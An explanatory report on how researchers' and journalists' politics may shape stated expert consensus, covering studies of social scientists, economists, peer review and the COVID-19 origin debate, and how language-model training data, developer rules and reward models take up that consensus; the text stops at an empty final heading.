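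The four lone teams may not explain the whole disagreement. In their supplement, Borjas and Breznau also grouped teams by the lead researcher's discipline alone. These broader categories should leave fewer teams without a comparison. The gap shrank to 0.068 but remained statistically significant, so the choice of outcome and weighting probably matters too.

Both sides tried to settle the question by running many versions of the analysis, and they got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions and, using a lenient threshold for significance, found an effect of politics in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found no significant effect in 81. The three exceptions were the published analysis and two close variants.

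These totals depend on which versions the researchers thought worth running. If every version in a set shares a doubtful decision, running hundreds of them adds little evidence about that decision. The critics would reply that they counted only justified versions, but researchers disagree about which versions are justified. In a related dispute, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) pointed out in *Reply to Auspurg* that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested".

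Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They deny that there was a coding error, see no new evidence that would require a correction, and note that they had already acknowledged the small sample. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and declared all of them fragile, and say this suggests the critics may be biased. But people usually re-examine studies they already doubt, so a run of failures is not surprising. The critics' record also doesn't affect whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

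The statistician Andrew Gelman had a different complaint. In a 2026 blog post, *The new rule in economics*, he noted that the original paper counted results as significant if chance would produce them up to 10% of the time, rather than the more usual 5%, and that the reply raised the limit to 20%. Readers answered that economists commonly use 10%. The main gap of 0.085 passes the stricter standard anyway, but the claim that 88% of the versions found an effect relies on the looser one. Gelman also thinks a noisy estimate is still some evidence of an effect's direction, as long as nobody selected it for its answer.

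### What remains of the result

After the dispute, the experiment is weak evidence that politics affected the estimates. With no adjustments and equal weight for every team, the gap in the supplement is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. That is consistent with no effect, but also with a gap of about 0.1. Heterodox Academy took the original paper as substantial evidence for the value of mixing political viewpoints in research teams, which is more than these numbers support. The blog post's title overstates the opposite case, because failing to detect an effect with only nine anti-immigration teams does not show that there isn't one.

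It is also unclear which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want. One commenter on the post noted that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. The researchers' expectations fit with this doubt. Before seeing the data, 55% thought immigration somewhat reduces support for welfare, and those who favoured immigration were about as likely to think so as those who opposed it.

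Even if the adjusted gap is real, the profession's lean would have moved the overall answer by much less than 0.085. Pro-immigration teams outnumbered anti-immigration teams by more than three to one, but their estimates differed less from the moderates' estimates. If there had been 20 teams on each side, and each side had behaved as Borjas and Breznau estimate, the average across all 71 teams would have been about 0.013 lower. That is roughly a tenth of the distance between the low and high estimates given earlier (−0.071 and 0.052). But the average estimate was almost exactly zero, so even this small shift could have turned "no effect" into "a slight decline". An AI system that repeated the field's average answer would pass on that difference.

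The experiment may also understate how much politics affects ordinary research. The organisers chose the question and supplied the data, so participants could not be selective about which questions to study, a practice that worried Duarte and colleagues. Participants also had little to gain from any particular answer. Because the organisers could see each person's stated views on immigration, some opponents may have described themselves as moderates, which would blur the comparison between groups.

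### Economists' politics and their estimates

Published research offers a much larger sample, but few researchers state their politics in print. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) therefore predicted economists' politics from the wording of their articles. They chose economics partly because other social sciences have too few Republicans for a comparison.

They started with economists whose politics they could observe. They took about 53,000 names from the American Economic Association's membership lists and matched them to records of campaign donations from 1979 to 2012 and to 35 petitions signed mainly by economists, for example for or against tax increases. They classified economists as left-wing if they gave more often to Democrats and signed more left-leaning petitions, and as right-wing if they did the reverse. If only donations or only petitions were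 available, they used those. None of the 238 economists who had both donated and signed petitions gave to one side and signed for the other.

Jelveh and colleagues then trained a machine-learning program to predict these labels from phrases in the economists' articles. The program took account of each article's topic, because a phrase can have different political associations in different subjects. Otherwise it might have learned only that, say, labour economists are more left-wing than finance economists, and not how the two sides write. The program predicted well for economists outside its training data, and the researchers used it to estimate the politics of the economists without labels.

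One study found that economists sort themselves into fields by politics. This suggests that politics is related to which questions people study, although it does not show that anyone neglected an important question. The study also found political differences between economists in the same field, even between those trying to measure the same quantity.

To see whether results differed as well as wording, Jelveh and colleagues collected estimates from published reviews on subjects such as minimum wages, job training, unions and the gender pay gap. Economists predicted to be left-wing tended to report estimates that favour government intervention, while those predicted to be right-wing tended to report ones that favour leaving markets alone.

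Their most striking example concerns the tax rate on the highest incomes. The best rate depends on how much people reduce their taxable income when taxes rise, whether by working less or by finding ways to avoid tax. Economists express this as an elasticity, *e*. If *e* is 0.2, a 10% cut in the share of each extra dollar that people keep reduces their taxable income by about 2%. A standard formula for the rate that raises the most revenue is

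top rate = 1 / (1 + *a* × *e*)

where *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top. With *a* at 1.5, a common figure for the United States, an elasticity of 0.2 gives a top rate of 77%, and an elasticity of 0.44 gives 60%. Jelveh and colleagues found a difference of this size in the recommended rate: 77% using the estimate from the most left-wing authors and 60% using the one from the most right-wing. Those are the two ends of the range, and most economists fall somewhere between them.

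The formula also makes the value judgment that the best tax rate is the one that raises the most revenue. This makes sense only if an extra dollar for the very rich is worth almost nothing compared with a dollar for everyone else. A person could accept the left-wing economists' elasticity and still want a rate below 77%.

### Why the correlation does not identify the biased side

Jelveh and colleagues say that their data cannot establish what causes the pattern. Politics may affect the estimates, but an economist who repeatedly finds that high taxes do little harm also has a reason to become a Democrat. As in the immigration experiment, training could influence both politics and estimates. Economists who keep finding large costs of taxation will also write about those costs, and a program that infers politics from text may mistake their findings for their politics.

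Proving that politics caused the gap would not show which side was wrong. Suppose left-wing economists report an elasticity of 0.2 because of their politics and right-wing economists report 0.44 because of theirs. If the true figure is 0.2, the left-wing economists have reached the correct answer for a bad reason, and only the right-wing economists are wrong. If it is 0.44, the reverse is true. The true figure could also lie between the two estimates or outside them, in which case both groups are wrong. Measuring either group's error requires some independent knowledge of the true figure.

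The same problem arises in the immigration experiment, where nobody knows the correct estimate. This matters for an AI that defers to experts because the consensus in a left-leaning field will usually be closer to the left-wing members' estimates. If those estimates are accurate, moving the answer towards the political centre would make it less accurate. One way to look for errors is to repeat the original studies and compare how often left- and right-leaning findings replicate.

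### Journalists and the candidates they cover

Journalists also lean left, but the best-known experiment on their choice of stories found no sign that their politics affects it. In 2020 the political scientists Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles published *There Is No Liberal Media Bias in Which News Stories Political Journalists Choose to Cover*. They emailed many political journalists at American newspapers in the name of someone about to run for a state legislature, and asked whether the journalist would be interested in an interview. The emails were identical except that each described the candidate, at random, as a conservative Republican, a progressive Democrat or a moderate from one of the parties.

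Journalists were about equally willing to cover candidates with different politics. Hassell and colleagues assigned the candidates' politics at random, so no other difference between the candidates could have hidden a preference, a safeguard that the research on economists lacked. The researchers also examined whom journalists followed on Twitter and confirmed that most were well to the left of centre, so a shortage of liberals cannot explain the result.

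The contrast with researchers may arise because political reporters work under a well-known rule to treat candidates of both parties fairly, and an editor or a rival paper can easily notice a breach. Sociologists have no similar rule for deciding whether to measure immigration as a total or a yearly flow. If so, political views should matter most where several choices are equally respectable and nobody checks which side the choice favors.

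Hassell and colleagues measured replies to an email, an early step in producing the news, rather than published articles. A reporter who interviews both candidates can still write more warmly about one of them. The experiment also did not test how journalists choose which scientific studies to report or which experts to quote, and those choices have more influence on what a reader, or a language model trained on news, learns about a field's consensus.

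## How published work becomes a stated consensus

A finding usually has to get through submission, peer review, literature reviews and official statements before it becomes part of a stated consensus. At each stage, someone can drop a sound result or let a weak one through, for political or other reasons.

### Peer review

In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few usually anonymous specialists and relies on their reports when deciding whether to publish it. To test whether politics affects the reports, researchers have written fictitious studies in two versions, with the same methods but opposite conclusions. Reviewers who judged only the methods would rate both versions the same.

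The psychologists Stephen Abramowitz, Beverly Gomes and Christine Abramowitz published an early experiment of this kind, *Publish or Politic*, in 1975. They asked other psychologists to assess a paper that described left-wing student activists as mentally healthier than other students in one version and less healthy in the other. The more liberal psychologists thought the paper more publishable, and its statistics sounder, when it described the activists as healthier. The less liberal ones showed no preference for either version.

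Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022) ran a similar test on Norwegian researchers in *Ideological biases in research evaluations?* Their fictitious study was about relations between a country's majority and its minorities. One version supported the theory that contact between groups improves relations, which suits the left, and the other supported the theory that groups living side by side come into conflict. The design was the same in both, but researchers rated its quality and relevance more highly when the results supported the contact theory. Changing the conclusion of a study on a non-political topic made no similar difference.

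The two experiments, almost half a century apart, found effects in the same direction. Neither shows that the reviewers were wrong to find one conclusion more believable. Many earlier studies support the contact theory, so it is reasonable to look harder for mistakes in a result that contradicts it. But a surprising result is a much stronger reason to doubt how a study was carried out than to doubt its design, and the Norwegian researchers were rating the design.

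Reviewers also defend theories that have nothing to do with politics. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a behavioural psychology journal versions of one manuscript with different results. They judged identical methods much more harshly when the results contradicted the approach they favoured. A reviewer who has spent a career on the contact theory could mark down a study that contradicts it for the same reason, whatever his politics.

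A biased review does less damage than one might infer from these experiments, because authors can try another journal. Suppose each journal accepts 50% of papers whose findings suit the research community's politics and 40% of equally good papers whose findings don't. After three attempts, 87.5% of the first group and 78.4% of the second will be in print. The gap narrows further with more attempts, though papers in the second group will more often end up in journals that fewer people read.

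### Results and opinions that stay private

Authors keep many of their own results out of journals. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 studies run through a programme that conducts survey experiments for American academics. The programme kept a record of every study, including those that were never published. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found no effect, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Most researchers who found no effect had moved on to another project.

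Leaving null results unpublished need not favour either party. Researchers may fail to write up a study finding that a diversity programme achieves nothing, or one finding that immigrants have no effect on crime. This produces a political skew only if researchers more readily write up the null results they like, and Franco and colleagues did not test whether they do.

Fear of colleagues' reactions can also keep people silent. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and colleagues interviewed 41 professors to find out which conclusions their field treats as taboo, then surveyed 470 about ten of them. The ten included the claims that gender bias is not the main reason there are fewer women in science and engineering, and that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. For each claim, some professors were completely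 certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false.

The professors who were more confident that a taboo claim was true were also more reluctant to say so. This reluctance can distort what outsiders hear. Suppose that 40 of 100 specialists believe a claim and 60 reject it. If half of the believers and 90% of the rest speak openly, the public will hear 20 specialists support the claim and 54 oppose it. Although nobody has lied, support will appear to be 27% when it is 40%.

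Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship, and as much fear of the consequences, as untenured ones. Yet most professors opposed suppressing research on moral grounds, and many felt contempt for colleagues who petition journals to retract papers on those grounds. Professors may therefore censor themselves partly because they overestimate how many of their colleagues would punish them.

Clark and colleagues relied on professors' reports of their own reluctance and did not compare what each professor believed with what they had published. Most of the invited professors did not reply, and those who felt silenced may have been more likely to answer. The taboo claims could also be false, in which case the silence would hide mistaken opinions. Still, the survey shows that public statements can misrepresent the balance of private opinion in a field, and on these ten questions they probably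 make the taboo view look rarer than it is.

### Reviews and citations

Anyone writing a literature review has to choose which of dozens or hundreds of studies to emphasise. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced through 242 papers the belief that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in people with a rare muscle disorder. Experiments had produced evidence on both sides, but nearly all later citations went to the few that supported the belief. Review articles then presented it as established, without adding new data. The disorder is not a partisan issue, so scientists can evidently reach a consensus without adequate evidence even when politics plays no part.

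A claim can also change as one author cites another. Kelkar (2026), in *What does it mean for social science scholarship to be "ideological"?*, gives an example from research on AltSchool, a chain of experimental schools funded by Silicon Valley investors. The journalist Rebecca Mead visited for The New Yorker and quoted the founder's hope that teachers would become "data-enabled" detectives. She also reported a wide gap between such ambitions and what she saw in the classroom. A widely cited academic book on internet platforms then presented the founder's phrase as Mead's conclusion about the school. A reader of the book would think that an independent observer had confirmed the change, although Mead had doubted it.

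Kelkar considers some of this work ideological because evidence seems unlikely to have changed the authors' minds. He admits that the authors could say the same of him. They could answer that they were studying the investors' worldview, not the classrooms, and that his objection reflects his own sympathy for that worldview. The misattributed quotation is easier to settle because anyone can look it up.

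### The political tone of the published record

The literature that survives this filtering leans left, according to the largest attempt to measure it. Manzi (2026), in *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024*, used language models to score about 600,000 abstracts from 0 (far right) to 10 (far left), with 5 as neutral. The abstracts came from 367 journals in eleven disciplines, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt*. Manzi tied points on the scale to the present-day positions of well-known American politicians and think tanks so that the models would apply the same standard to every abstract.

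The model classed 180,311 social science abstracts, about 30% of the total, as relevant to current political debates. Roughly 90% of those leaned left, or about 27% of all the abstracts. The average politically relevant abstract was left of centre in every discipline in every year. All the disciplines moved further left after 1990, mainly because newer authors were further left than those already in the field. Economics, political science and other fields close to policy had moved slightly to the right in the 1970s and 1980s.

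Manzi checked the method by having the model score article summaries from organisations with known politics, and it put them on the correct sides. It also found nothing political in papers on theoretical mathematics. These checks show that the model can tell left from right and political work from non-political work. The 90% figure depends on where the model places the centre, and the checks are weaker evidence about that, because a model can rank papers correctly from left to right and still put the centre in the wrong place.

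Abstracts may also use fashionable political language that has little to do with the data, because authors write them partly to attract editors. The subject alone can make an abstract seem left-wing. A paper reporting that landlords reply less often to black applicants would probably score above 5, but the score doesn't measure whether the finding is true. Manzi's result therefore shows a lean in the literature but leaves open whether there is skew, which requires error.

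The scores also use the American political spectrum of 2025. A British or Australian article on public health care might score as left-wing for a position that conservatives in its own country accept. Using the same spectrum for articles from 1965 has an advantage, because any change in the scores must come from the articles, but the scores do not measure how readers at the time saw those articles.

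The model learned to judge politics from text that includes a great deal of academic writing. If it learned to treat the assumptions of that writing as neutral, it would score left-leaning abstracts too close to the centre, and the true lean would be larger than Manzi reports. If it learned to associate subjects such as inequality with the left, it would exaggerate the lean. Manzi found similar results with other datasets and methods, so they are unlikely to come from a quirk of one procedure, but those checks could miss an error that language models share.

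Ringgenberg, Shu and Werner (2022), in *The Politics of Academic Research*, measured the political leaning of academic articles by who cited them, without reading the articles. They used voting records to place members of Congress on a scale from left to right. They then scored think tanks by which members cited them in speeches, and academic articles by which think tanks cited them. An article that conservative think tanks often cite counts as conservative.

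By this measure, economics and political science lean left, while finance and accounting lean right. The difference persists among articles on the same topic. Liberal think tanks are more likely to cite an article about financial markets if it appeared in an economics journal, and conservative ones if it appeared in a finance journal. Yet Ringgenberg and colleagues also cite a voter registration study that found professors at the top 20 finance departments lean considerably to the left. So a profession can lean one way while its published work is more useful to the other side.

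Manzi gave an obscure article the same weight as a famous one, whereas the other method counts only articles that think tanks cite. Think tanks cite research that supports their arguments, so their citations show who finds a result useful, and a true result can be very useful to one party. Neither method checks any conclusion against the evidence.

### The 2026 commission

The chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University in St. Louis asked ten scholars to judge directly whether politics had lowered standards in the humanities and the most closely related social sciences. Vanderbilt released the scholars' report on 5 June, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Vanderbilt- and WashU-commissioned report on politicization of humanities fields sparks controversy* (2026).

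In *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities*, Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues (2026) are concerned that some fields treat politically charged questions as settled when the evidence has not settled them, producing what they call an "artificial consensus". They do not object to professors' political lean as such. They note that mathematicians are also more liberal than the electorate, which is no reason to doubt mathematics.

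Politics may shape a field's stated consensus without any conspiracy. Every discipline needs a way to keep out cranks, and a physics journal is right to ignore plans for a perpetual motion machine. If the members of a field come to regard an open question, such as the social causes of crime, as equally settled, they will reject dissenting papers as bad work. Dissenters then find it harder to publish and win promotion, and the field gradually fills with people who are content with the accepted answer. To an outsider, it looks much like a field that has settled the question properly.

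One of their examples is a 2023 paper claiming that women hunt in 79% of foraging societies, contrary to the prevailing view that men do almost all the hunting. Fifteen specialists reanalysed the data and found serious errors in the method. An internal report for the commission concludes that the paper passed review because it seemed to undo harm from gender stereotypes. That is a guess about the reviewers' motives, as journals also favour surprising results. The field also corrected itself when a journal published the reanalysis the following year.

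Boghossian and colleagues' verdicts vary by field. In philosophy, they found problems mostly in one subfield, the study of sex and gender. In history, they found some politicised work alongside a larger body of research that tolerates many views. They judged anthropology the worst, with a widespread decline in standards and routine punishment of dissent. Accounts of sociology differ. The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va. Humanities scholars push back on national report alleging politicized scholarship* (2026) calls the criticism of the field moderate, but the commission's sociologist puts it beside anthropology at the heavily politicised end (Rubin, in *Report Reflections, Part 1*, places literary studies and history in the middle).

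Rubin adds that how political a field looks depends heavily on what one measures. Conference themes, presidential speeches and public scandals make a field look most political, but they are also the most superficial evidence. There are few studies of the quality of ordinary research, and hardly any records of how often scholars censor themselves or are denied promotion over their conclusions.

The report by Boghossian and colleagues has the same weakness. They say that their examples illustrate the problems without establishing how common they are, and that their conclusions lack the quantitative evidence a peer-reviewed study would need. In *On the Subordination of Scholarship to Politics*, a follow-up article in The Philosophers' Magazine, a member of the commission repeats that it could not rigorously establish how pervasive the problems are.

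Several scholars criticised in the report say that it misrepresents them. Akhil Gupta, a former president of the American Anthropological Association, told Inside Higher Ed that the commission had quoted him out of context. The anthropologist Charles Hale said that nobody had contacted him and that the evidence was "scant and cherry-picked". The report presents him as a relativist, someone who denies that evidence can support a claim independently of values. In *A Response to the Report on Scholarship in the Humanities*, Hale (2026) replies that he instead believes researchers become more objective when they state openly how their background may affect what they see. Kottak, in *A Hit Job with Footnotes*, points out that some anthropologists study skeletons, ancient remains and the structure of languages, using methods that any empiricist would recognise.

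Professional bodies objected too. The president of the American Council of Learned Societies complained that the commission had not consulted the societies of the fields it criticised most (ACLS, *Joy Connolly Responds to State of Scholarship Report in Chronicle Letter*, 2026). The American Anthropological Association rejected the verdict on its field. Chapters of the American Association of University Professors at the two universities asked the chancellors to rescind the report and criticised its authors for not disclosing who had paid for it. *A weak response to the "Boghossian Report" by the AAUP chapters* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, criticised the chapters' statement.

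Antonia LoLordo, interim chair of philosophy at the University of Virginia, told The Cavalier Daily that she did not find the report's central claims particularly plausible, but might feel differently if the commission had published all its evidence. Vanderbilt's website now has supporting chapters on anthropology, history, literary studies and sociology, but lists none on philosophy. Henrich, a member of the commission, wrote the anthropology chapter. LoLordo also thinks the main political pressure on research into sex and gender now comes from state laws and restrictions on federal funding. Boghossian and colleagues acknowledge that pressure and warn against answering left-wing scholarship with a right-wing equivalent.

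The latest reply, Davis's *On Proper Objects of Study* (2026), addresses the principle behind the report and argues that other disciplines also serve goals chosen in advance. The commission had anticipated this point with the example of medicine, which exists to promote health. It answered that medical research does so only if researchers judge their results by the evidence alone. On that view, a field may pursue social justice as long as researchers do not use that goal to decide which findings count as true.

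The commission is much more persuasive about how a false consensus could form than about how often one has formed. It advises university administrators to defer to specialists as a rule, but if a whole field seems to be failing, to consult dissenters within it and experts in neighbouring fields with better standards. Someone still has to decide which neighbouring fields have better standards, and the commission says this takes judgment.

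### Official statements

Professional associations can turn one side of a dispute into the stated position of a field. In 2023 the American Anthropological Association cancelled an annual-meeting panel on the relevance of biological sex to anthropology. The association said the session would harm vulnerable members and relied on assumptions contrary to "the settled science in our discipline". Boghossian and colleagues reply that science has not settled the question in the way the association implied.

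Anthropologists had proposed the panel, so at least some of them disagreed with the association, but an outsider who found only its announcement would conclude that anthropologists agree. The announcement also combined a claim about the evidence with a value judgment about harm. At the time, the association was reconsidering how it reviews public policy statements, and its task force recommended changes that November (Heyward-Rotimi, Oliver and colleagues, 2023, *Task Force on AAA Procedures for Producing Public Policy Position Statements Report*).

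Ringgenberg and colleagues found that research from federal agencies and regional Federal Reserve banks tends to lean towards the current president's party more than university research does. A reader who relies on official reports to avoid the politics of universities may therefore pick up those of the current government.

### The origin of COVID-19

Early statements about the origin of COVID-19 show how a claim can go further than its evidence. On 19 February 2020, when the virus had been known for less than two months, 27 scientists published a letter in The Lancet, a leading medical journal. They condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin and wrote that scientists overwhelmingly believed it came from wildlife. In March, Kristian Andersen and four other scientists published *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* in Nature Medicine. They concluded that the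 virus was not a laboratory construct and wrote that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible.

Ruling out a deliberately engineered virus requires different evidence from ruling out a laboratory accident. Andersen and colleagues argued that nobody designing a virus would have chosen the way SARS-CoV-2 binds to human cells, and that its genome did not match any virus known to be used as a starting point for engineering. They also noted that related viruses in pangolins had a very similar binding site, so one could arise naturally. These are good arguments against deliberate construction from known parts, but much weaker ones against an accident in which a researcher caught a natural virus that a laboratory had collected but never described. They acknowledged that it was impossible at the time to prove or disprove the theories they discussed.

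Private messages released by a congressional committee in 2023 showed that the authors had been less certain than their published conclusion implied. In early February 2020 Andersen told colleagues that an accidental escape was likely, and in April, after publication, he wrote that he was still not fully convinced that no laboratory culture had been involved. The authors say they changed their minds as new data arrived, as scientists should. That explains why they came to doubt an accidental escape, but Andersen's remaining uncertainty in April is hard to reconcile with such a firm published conclusion.

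Journalists and technology companies then treated the matter as closed. The Washington Post described a Republican senator's remarks about a laboratory as a debunked conspiracy theory, then removed those words in 2021 because nobody had determined where the virus came from. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. In May of that year, 18 scientists wrote in Science that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable, and Facebook stopped removing such posts later that month.

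Better evidence for a natural origin came afterwards. Michael Worobey, one of the 18, led a 2022 study that found that the earliest known patients lived unusually close to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, including those with no known link to it. Critics reply that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there. In 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a survey of 168 virologists and other specialists. On average, they put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%.

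The origin of the virus was still an open question in mid-2025. That June, the World Health Organization's advisory group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the necessary information. Earlier that year, the CIA had judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. The early declarations may therefore have been right about where the virus came from, but they wrongly presented a probable answer as settled and classed an accident with wilder rumours about a biological weapon.

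Politics probably contributed to the silence that followed. The biologist Alina Chan, another of the 18, told NBC News that scientists had feared being associated with Donald Trump, who had blamed a Wuhan laboratory. But the 27 scientists could not have written the Lancet letter in response to Trump's claim, because he made it in April 2020, more than two months after the letter.

The letter's signatories came from several countries and had other reasons to write. They said they wanted to support Chinese colleagues, whose cooperation the world needed. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran a group that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Lancet disclosed this connection only in 2021. Many virologists also feared that suspicion of a laboratory would bring tighter limits on their research. They would have had the same interest in avoiding those limits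 if they had all been conservatives.

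## How language models take up expert consensus

A language model can pick up an expert consensus through pre-training, post-training or retrieval once experts, journalists and official bodies have written it down. At each stage, developers decide which texts and answers to give more weight, and most of those decisions favour the kinds of writing that experts produce.

### Pre-training

Pre-training begins with billions of web pages, many of which are adverts, duplicated menus or spam. To remove them, developers use a quality filter, a program that scores each page and discards most of the low-scoring ones. OpenAI built an influential one for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended. The company trained the filter to distinguish examples of good text (Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended) from random web pages, so it gave higher scores to pages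 that resembled the good examples.

OpenAI also repeated its preferred sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 44% of the filtered web pages. A sentence in Wikipedia was therefore used nearly eight times as often, on average, as one from those pages.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt such a filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers to see whose writing it favours. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each difference was modest. For example, a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with degrees went with a one-point increase in the average score. Scores also tended to be higher in Democratic-leaning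 counties, but those counties are often more urban and better educated, so the filter may not have been responding to politics.

The filter measured style rather than accuracy, so a false story written like a newspaper report passed about as easily as a true one. Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores for about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record of factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. Some developers now have a language model rate how educational each page is, which probably still favours text that reads like a textbook.

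Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leaning of the text that remains after this selection. They sampled documents from the training data of three open models and had two other language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
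|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8:1 |
| Dolmino 3 (more selective) | Late pre-training | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7:1 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3:1 |
| The Pile | Pre-training | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6:1 |
| Example replies for OLMo 3 | Post-training | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3:1 |
| Ranked replies for OLMo 3 | Post-training | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5:1 |

About 95% of the pre-training documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. The true ratio may be higher, because the method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in tests on human-labelled articles.

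Stricter filtering did not increase the lean. Dolmino, the more carefully filtered of the two collections used to train the model OLMo 3, has a slightly lower ratio than Dolma. But a journal article that states a skewed conclusion in a detached tone would probably count as neutral, so these percentages could miss much of the text that conveys a skewed consensus.

Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. Across eight policy areas, including migration and welfare, the models' positions correlated with those in their training documents at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation uses only eight areas and the four pre-training collections correlate with one another at 0.96. A model would therefore probably match a collection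 it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

An earlier experiment is better evidence that training text affects a model's positions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) further trained existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved slightly towards the politics of the new text.

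### Rules, raters and answer keys

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and an even smaller share of it is political, but the political text is more one-sided. In The Pile, a pretraining dataset, 46% of the documents with a position on migration supported tighter limits. In a set of example replies for post-training, 16% of those with a position on migration did. More than half of all the positions in those replies concerned civil rights, protection of minorities and equality. Common keywords, such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", suggest that many of the examples teach a model how to handle prejudiced requests. Much of the political lean at this stage may therefore come from developers' efforts to prevent offensive replies and have little to do with what experts believe.

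Developers also write rules for contested subjects and use them to produce and grade training examples. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even if this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to give balanced information in neutral words on contested political questions, but where the evidence is clear, to say so plainly.

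OpenAI's rules for its models are called the Model Spec. In versions published since February 2025, OpenAI asks the models to use reliable sources and to present well-supported conclusions as stronger than poorly supported ones. If a question has several serious answers, the models should give each one attention in proportion to its factual support and its acceptance. Support and acceptance usually go together, but a view that experts accept partly for political reasons is more widely accepted than its factual support warrants. The rule does not specify which should count for more in that case.

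Anthropic's rule leaves Claude freer to depart from an official consensus. To do that well, Claude has to judge the evidence itself, but much of what it has learned about the evidence comes from experts' writing.

The rules affect a model only through the people and programs that grade its replies. A rater with a few minutes to compare two answers about immigration and welfare cannot reanalyse the surveys, so she will probably look for a reputable source and choose the answer that agrees with it. For questions with fixed answers, developers use an answer key, which they often take from authoritative text. If that text is mistaken, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

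### Rewarding a model for the truth

Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model to score answers, then use those scores to train the chatbot. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models lean left, and whether they still do when trained only to reward truth.

To test for political lean, researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement said that investment in clean energy would create jobs, and the right-leaning one said that clean energy subsidies waste taxpayers' money. Three public reward models, which other developers had trained on people's ratings, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

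People's ratings reflect politeness, helpfulness and perhaps politics as well as accuracy. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four collections:

- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other subjects, based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to draw out false answers
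- 4,000 simple true and false statements that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini.

Political material made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. One question was about what was mainly to blame for recent global warming, and the answer key gave "human actions". The researchers removed the political examples they found before training.

The researchers trained reward models from three sizes of an open model called Pythia, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on each of the four collections. They ran each of the 12 combinations five times on different divisions of the data. In 11 of the 12, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

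The lean varied a great deal by topic. The table shows the left-leaning statement's average lead, overall and by topic, from the researchers' statistical analysis. A negative number means the right-leaning statement scored higher.

| Topic | Reward models trained on people's ratings | Reward models trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
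| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Minimum wage | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |

Reward scores have no natural unit, but the usual training method gives a lead of *d* points a meaning:

probability of ranking the higher-scoring answer first = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A probability of 50% would mean no lean. A lead of 0.23, as on unions, corresponds to a probability of about 56%, and a lead of 0.07 to 52%. The models trained on people's ratings leaned much further, reaching about 80% on climate change, but the two columns are only roughly comparable because the models may use different scales.

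Even a small lead can matter once a developer trains a chatbot on the scores. In theory, under the standard training method, a lead of *d* multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^(*d*/β), where β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.10 multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer over the right-leaning one by 2.7. Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so they did not observe this effect in a chatbot.

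### Why the result fits both explanations

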